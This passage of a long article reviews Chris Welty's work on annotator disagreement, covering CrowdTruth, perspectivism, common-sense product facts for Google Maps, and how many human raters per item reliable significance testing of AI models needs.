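CrowdTruth outperformed majority voting in all four comparisons, and by the most on the news and sound tasks, where workers could give any number of answers. Quality levelled off at about 8 workers for the medical sentences, 5 for the tweets and 10 for the news, but was still rising at 10 for the sounds. Majority voting rarely accepted a wrong answer, but it did worse overall because it missed so many right ones, finding only 15 percent of the valid keywords for sounds.

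Some of that advantage comes from how the team set up the comparison. For each task they chose the CrowdTruth cut-off that gave the best result, which was 0.6 for the medical sentences but only 0.05 for the news. They did not tune the majority vote, whose cut-off stayed at half the workers, with the most popular answer as a fallback. Within any one item, CrowdTruth ranks the answers in the same order as a plain count of votes, since it divides every count by the same number. A plain count with a lower cut-off might therefore have done nearly as well, but the team did not test one. On the sound task, they ended up accepting every keyword from workers who had passed the spam check, and by that standard the method that accepts the most keywords wins.

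The correct answers are another weak point. Where the crowd and the experts disagreed, one member of the research team decided alone who was right. When the team used only the experts' labels as the standard, majority voting did as well as CrowdTruth on the medical sentences, although CrowdTruth still did better on news and sounds. The team attributed the lower scores to errors and omissions by the experts. The case against majority voting is therefore strong for open-ended tasks but rather weak for medical relations, the problem that started the collaboration.

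### Is truth relative?

*Truth Is a Lie* starts from the claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and has most to do with agreement and consensus. The experiments cannot support a claim this broad, because they only concern what sentences express. They show that many sentences allow several reasonable readings and that a large enough crowd will choose among them in fairly stable proportions. No number of annotators could settle whether gadolinium can cause the fibrosis, because that depends on what happens in patients.

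Aroyo and Welty rely on this distinction themselves. One of their sentences says that a physician was the first to identify "the relationship between" haemophilia and a joint disease, haemophilic arthropathy. Medical experts marked it as expressing a cause because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease. Aroyo and Welty counted that as a mistake, since the sentence mentions only a relationship. They could only call it a mistake by assuming that there is a fact about what the sentence states, whatever the experts believe.

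Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, distinguishes questions whose answers can be checked from those whose answers can't. At a livestock competition, the average guess at the weight of an ox was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight, which anyone could verify with a scale, was 1,198. If one person thinks a remark expresses gratitude and two others think it expresses approval, there is no such check, and outvoting the first person doesn't make that person wrong.

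Many tasks mix questions of interpretation with questions of fact. In the sound experiment, one worker heard a balloon popping and another heard a gunshot. Both answers fairly describe the sound, but they cannot both be right about its source, which the person who recorded it presumably knew. The seventh myth has a similar problem. Aroyo and Welty suggest that annotators would have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001. Both opinions of him and the record of what he had done changed in that time.

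A paid crowd always includes some people who click at random, and it would be hard to justify discarding anyone's answers if truth were entirely relative. CrowdTruth first removes the least clear sentences, so that workers aren't penalized for getting a difficult batch. It then compares each worker's answers with those of all the others combined, and with those of each other worker individually. A worker counts as low quality only if they consistently disagree with the crowd and generally don't agree with any other individual. Aroyo and Welty report that these measures are more than 90 percent effective at identifying bad workers. In the four-task study, workers who chose "none" also had to explain why in writing, because "none" was otherwise the quickest way to get paid.

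These precautions are sensible, but they protect a minority view only if someone else in the crowd shares it. A careful worker whose background consistently leads them to unusual readings can look the same as someone clicking at random. With 15 workers per sentence, a small community may well have only one member in the group.

Welty's Google Research page now describes his subject as "the continuous nature of truth in the presence of a diversity of perspectives". That is closer to CrowdTruth, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how clearly an example supports an answer.

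### The debate in 2026

The narrower claim, that disagreement often carries information, has held up well. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, lists Aroyo and Welty first among those who questioned the idea of a single correct label. It also cites a later study by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski of judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, and that noise alone could not explain it.

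Researchers now call the approach perspectivism, though not all of them use the word the same way. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), the weak form may give some annotators more weight than others but still produces a single label. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), the weak form keeps every annotator's labels, and the strong form also uses them to train and evaluate models.

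Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) take the argument furthest in *The Consensus Trap*. They reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that majority voting silences minorities, especially in judgements about toxic or unsafe content. In one study they cite, changing who sat on a simulated jury changed 14 percent of the decisions about toxicity. They object to treating annotators as "noisy sensors" whose errors can be removed statistically, because the outliers removed are sometimes the most important answers. The same objection applies to CrowdTruth's filter for bad workers.

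Munir and colleagues also found that many AI teams resist keeping disagreement, fearing that subjective labels will make results impossible to reproduce. The researchers treat this resistance as an institutional barrier, but there is a practical difficulty behind it. When they chose papers for their own review, they accepted those that two of three reviewers wanted and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They had little choice, because they had to either include or exclude each paper. A moderator likewise must either remove a post or leave it up. Keeping all the labels lets people see whom a decision overrules, but somebody still has to choose a rule for making the decision.

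Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, defend a more moderate view, that people construct every ground truth through their choices and that each ground truth is reliable only in its own context. One team trained a program to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74 percent accuracy. When they merged the types into 5, a newly trained program reached 92 percent. Neither set of labels is the true one, and which is better depends on what the people choosing a landing site need to know. Their example of a well-known mushroom data set also shows that people don't construct the facts being labeled. Its compilers classed species of unknown edibility as "poisonous". They could have chosen differently, but no label affects what happens to someone who eats one of the mushrooms. This more moderate view keeps most of what Aroyo and Welty were right about without the relativism.

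Separating error from real difference remains difficult. Some disagreement comes from poor recordings or badly designed forms, which researchers can fix. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* distinguishes this from disagreement rooted in who the annotators are, but acknowledges that many cases contain both. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses statistics to estimate how much of the variation comes from hard items, individual annotators' habits, passing circumstances, and particular pairs of annotators who tend to judge alike or differently. In its case study, again on whether one sentence follows from another, some pairs consistently agreed and others consistently diverged, which random error would not produce.

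*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) deals with arguments that leave a premise unstated. It proposes looking for votes that are unusual for the person who cast them, on the grounds that these are the most likely to be inconsistent. This would be fairer to a lone dissenter than CrowdTruth's method of comparing workers with each other, because someone who always disagrees with the others can still be consistent. It would not be enough to catch spam, though, because a worker who gives the same answer to every question is also consistent.

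## Google Research: from Docs and Maps to the evaluation of Gemini

Welty left IBM in the summer of 2014. His first project at Google became Explore, a Google Docs feature that suggested information and images related to what a person was writing. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, has since replaced it. According to his Google profile, he also spent several years with the Google Maps team, working on user reports about places. These reports often conflict, so his Amsterdam research was directly relevant.

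### Common sense for Google Maps

To tell people where to buy an umbrella nearby, Google Maps needs data on what each shop sells, and very little of that data is online. Welty, Aroyo and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Label Sparsity With Class-Level Common Sense for Google Maps*, report that fewer than 30 percent of stores worldwide had a website when the project began in 2017. Web pages and merchants' data feeds together covered less than 0.001 percent of possible store-product pairs.

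The team filled the gap with general facts that everybody knows, for example that grocery stores sell milk and don't sell asphalt. Once confirmed, even a single time, such a fact provides a provisional answer for every grocery store on the map, which information about a particular shop can override. These facts therefore allow exceptions, unlike the "is a" links that OntoClean checks.

Three groups supplied the data. Paid raters judged about 25,000 pairs of a store type and a product type. The system used these judgments to infer billions of provisional facts about individual stores, 99 percent of them negative. Maps users answered yes-or-no questions about places they had visited. Paid operators phoned stores and asked about 40,000 combinations of a store and a product, to check the rest.

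The raters could answer "always", "sometimes" or "never" available, or say they didn't know. The team's hypothesis was that the spread of their answers would match the spread in the world. If 70 percent of raters say that grocery stores sell oat milk, then 70 percent of grocery stores should sell it. Each pair gets a score:

score = (always + ½ × sometimes) / (always + sometimes + never)

For canopy beds at furniture stores, four raters chose "always" and one chose "sometimes", for a score of 4.5/5, or 0.9. The team compared such scores with the share of users who said yes at each store. In their best version of the task, nearly half the categories fell in the lowest range of error, which they took as clear support for the hypothesis.

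The measure doesn't suit the hypothesis very well, though. Suppose that exactly 70 percent of grocery stores sell oat milk and the raters' score is 0.7. The team's formula still gives an average error of 0.42, because the score is off by 0.3 for every store that sells it and by 0.7 for every store that doesn't. Low errors therefore mainly show that raters know what nearly all stores of a type sell, or what nearly none do. That was still useful, and these questions, unlike most in the CrowdTruth experiments, have answers that somebody can check by phoning the store.

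Subsumption, which Welty had studied earlier, saved a great deal of work. Once raters had said that auto parts stores never sell groceries, the system did not ask whether those stores sell dairy. Some products fell under two categories with different answers. Batteries, for example, are both electronics, which pharmacies don't sell, and household products, which pharmacies sometimes sell. In such cases the system kept the more positive answer, so it still asked whether pharmacies sell batteries.

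The store sells the product in fewer than 4 percent of possible store-product pairs, and users dislike repeatedly answering "no". Some questions were so obvious (fish heads at a hardware store) that people suspected a trick and said they were unsure, and a few were shared on social media as jokes. The team used the raters' answers to find products that only some stores of a given type sell, and asked users about those instead. Google's profile also lists a later project on restaurant menus, which limited how often users could dismiss a question or answer "unsure".

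The team had expected raters to know their own countries best. For restaurants, this was true for Japan, but raters from elsewhere did better on the United States and India, and slightly better on Brazil. Welty and colleagues suggest that foreigners judging American restaurants think of the big chains, which make up much of the market. The final system ignored raters' countries. It launched in mid-2020, but its effect on search is proprietary, so outsiders can't judge how much the general facts contributed.

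Aroyo was at Google Research by March 2022, when this paper came out. The bibliography dblp lists her other joint work with Welty from these years: publications with the CrowdTruth group until 2021, *Metrology for AI* with Praveen Paritosh in 2019, two columns on bets about the future of AI in 2019 and 2020, and a first paper on the Maps project in 2021.

In *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame* (2022), Welty, Aroyo and two colleagues conceded that without a rigorous statistical basis, the analysis of disagreement can resemble "a high-tech form of tea-leaf-reading". Welty has tried to supply that basis in much of the research he has published since then. He and Aroyo wrote two papers on it in 2023 with Christopher Homan of the Rochester Institute of Technology and Shira Wein, then an intern at Google.

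### When is one model really better than another?

Leaderboards rank AI models by their scores on a test, and the gaps are often so small that chance could explain them. The usual safeguard is a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference between the models (the null hypothesis). By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

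Standard tests assume that each item has one right answer and that each model gives one response, so the only source of chance is the choice of items. In *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) point out that responses vary too, because raters disagree and a model may answer the same question differently each time. Their null hypothesis is that both models' responses come from the same distribution, whereas earlier work had usually used the hypothesis that the gap in performance is zero.

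Their test simulates data for which that hypothesis is true. For each item, it pools the responses of models A and B, draws two new sets from the pool as if they came from two models, and scores both against the human ratings. Repeating this many times shows how large a gap in scores chance alone produces, and the researcher compares the real gap with those results.

The team built a simulator to test how accurate such p-values are. It creates 1,000 items with five ratings each. Model A's responses come from the same distribution as the human ratings, while model B's are shifted by a random amount up to a limit ε. The simulator can produce as many new test sets as needed, so the team could calculate the true p-value and compare it with the estimate from a single set.

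When the models differed only slightly (ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1), the method that kept all five responses per item came within 0.002 of the true p-value. The method that used only the first response was off by 0.063, which is more than the 0.05 significance threshold. Each figure is for the metric, out of eight, that worked best for that method. When two models are close, an estimate of significance based on a single response per item can be nearly worthless.

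### How many ratings does each item need?

Wein and colleagues had fixed the number of ratings per item at five. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), again including Welty, varied it in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They fitted the simulator to seven data sets, mostly of offensive or abusive language, in which several people had rated each item. The simulator could then generate similar data with any number of items (N) and responses per item (K).

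Their main metric is the difference in mean absolute error. If ḡᵢ is the average human rating of item i, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two models' average responses, it is

(1/N) Σ (|b̄ᵢ − ḡᵢ| − |āᵢ − ḡᵢ|)

which is positive when model A is closer to the raters. With 1,000 items, this metric needed at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference reliably. That makes 25,000 ratings, far more than most test sets contain. For a fixed total, it was usually better to have fewer items and more raters, sometimes as many as 100 per item.

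For a simpler metric, which counts the items on which each model comes closer to the raters, adding items helped more than adding raters. Homan and colleagues explain this with an example in which model A wins an item because its error is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12. If another group of raters had put A's error at 0.11, A would still have won, so extra raters add little. An average error changes with every such shift, and more raters make it steadier.

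### Splitting a fixed budget

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) treated this as a budget question, asking whether a team that can pay for a certain number of ratings should buy a few for each of many items or many for each of a few. The ratings in this study are categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic", so the metrics are different.

Suppose that ten people rate two comments. Six call the first one toxic, and nine call the second one toxic. By majority vote both are toxic, but the distributions of answers are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). Total variation measures the distance between them:

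½ (|0.6 − 0.9| + |0.4 − 0.1|) = 0.3

Pandita and colleagues leave out the ½ and would get 0.6, but this doesn't change which of two models is closer to the raters. Suppose one model, asked ten times about the first comment, answers "toxic" six times, and another answers "toxic" every time. Accuracy compares only the most common answers, so it counts both models as right. The total variation distance from the raters is 0 for the first model and 0.4 for the second.

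The team fitted their simulator to five sets of ratings:

- Toxicity, with 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters.
- DICES, with 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. Aroyo led this project, and Welty is not among its eight authors.
- D3code, with 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness.
- Two questions from Jobs, a set of 2,000 tweets about work with five raters each.

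In the simulator, each item has a set of probabilities β for the possible answers. The raters and model A both answer according to β. Model B answers according to (1 − ε)β + εr, where r is random noise, so it is always the worse model. The team tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings in total and from 1 to 500 raters per item. (Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, give 100 to 50,000 as the number of items, but in the study it is the number of items times the number of raters.)

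The table gives the smallest budget that made the difference significant when ε was 0.3. The figure in brackets is the number of raters per item that produced the lowest p-value at that budget. "Wins" counts the items on which each model has the smaller total variation. KL divergence is another measure of the distance between distributions.

| Data set | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
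|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
| D3code | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

The best split depends mostly on the metric. For accuracy, one or two raters per item were best on every set except the third Jobs question, which has 12 possible answers; there were five sets in all. More responses can make accuracy less useful, because the noise in model B's answers averages out and its most common answer becomes the right one. Total variation never needed more than 1,000 ratings, but it worked best with at least 40 raters per item.

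Korn and Welty advise practitioners that they often need more than ten raters per item, instead of the customary one to five, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if divided well. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* turned this into a rule that at least ten raters are needed, though it also explained that accuracy works best with only a few.

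### How far to trust the numbers

The figure of 1,000 ratings assumes ε = 0.3, which makes model B noticeably worse. Comparing closer models, such as two leading models that are nearly equal, takes more ratings. Homan and colleagues' figure of 25,000 or more came from a different metric and, in their main experiments, much smaller differences of 0.05 and 0.1.

The best splits also leave very few items. In the DICES row, 500 ratings at 80 per item cover six conversations, and in the last row, 250 ratings at 240 per item cover one tweet. So few items may be enough to detect a difference that the simulator has spread evenly over all items, but they would be a poor test of a chatbot, which may be safe in those six conversations and dangerous in another. A benchmark with 80 raters for each of 100 conversations would take 8,000 ratings.

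Pandita and colleagues also measured the width of confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true gap between the models probably lies. Total variation gave the narrowest intervals with one to eight raters per item on the five sets, far fewer than the 40 to 240 that gave the lowest p-values. The comparison isn't entirely fair to large groups of raters, since the measured gap tends to grow along with the interval. Still, whether a team needs "more than ten" raters per item depends on which kind of reliability it wants.

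Other evidence favors rating more items with fewer ratings each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined how often a repeated study would rank systems in the same order. Rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The data had only three ratings per item, so this result can't show what happens with 20 or 100. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that also favors this approach for large budgets, under particular assumptions about comparisons with two possible outcomes.

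The simulator is the weakest part of the case. Most of the original data sets have only about five ratings per item, so the simulator has to assume how 100 people would answer. It also makes model B worse by adding random noise, whereas real models tend to make systematic mistakes. And it increases the number of model responses along with the number of raters, so part of the benefit may come from sampling the models more often, which is much cheaper than adding raters.

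Pandita and colleagues have not tested their predictions on newly collected ratings, which they said their lab could not afford. In July 2026, Pandita and Homan still listed this as future work in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*. They also planned to model individual raters, because the simulator treats every rating as independent even though one person usually rates many items.

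Adding raters doesn't help if they still leave out people who would judge differently, and a p-value can't show that anyone is missing. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a follow-up to DICES, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, including Aroyo but not Welty, asked 630 people to judge about 1,000 AI-generated images. On a scale from 0 to 4, women rated the images' harm to themselves at 1.08 on average, and men rated it at 0.85. Trained safety raters also passed many images that others found biased.

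### Gemini, safety benchmarks and views on AI

Welty now works on Gemini in New York. According to Google's profile, he has contributed to the human evaluation of its models and to how they handle multi-turn conversations, including in speech and in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. Homan and colleagues describe how to adapt their method to chatbot answers, which have no fixed set of categories. People rate the answers of two models, and the test compares the two distributions of ratings without a gold standard. Pandita and Homan list multi-turn conversations among the cases they have yet to study.

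Welty was also one of many co-authors on version 0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark, which a working group at the industry consortium MLCommons published in 2024. It defined 13 hazard categories and tested chatbots on seven of them, using 43,090 prompts built from templates. It covered only adults chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and the working group warned against using it to assess whether a system was safe. MLCommons replaced it in December 2024 with version 1.0, called AILuminate.

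Some of his other proposals concern how AI researchers work. In a magazine column called "The AI Bookie", he and his co-authors invited researchers to bet on their predictions. They reported in 2021 that everyone liked the idea but almost nobody had placed a bet. He has also proposed that conferences pay reviewers in a digital currency of their own. A reviewer would earn one coin for each approved review, and an author whose paper needed three reviews would pay three coins plus a tax for the organisers.

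Welty's published comments on AI safety are about measurement. In March 2026, he and Korn wrote that the assumption of one right label per input breaks down as AI moves into subjective areas such as ethics and the recognition of harmful intent. They added that even where there is a single truth, it may not be measurable.
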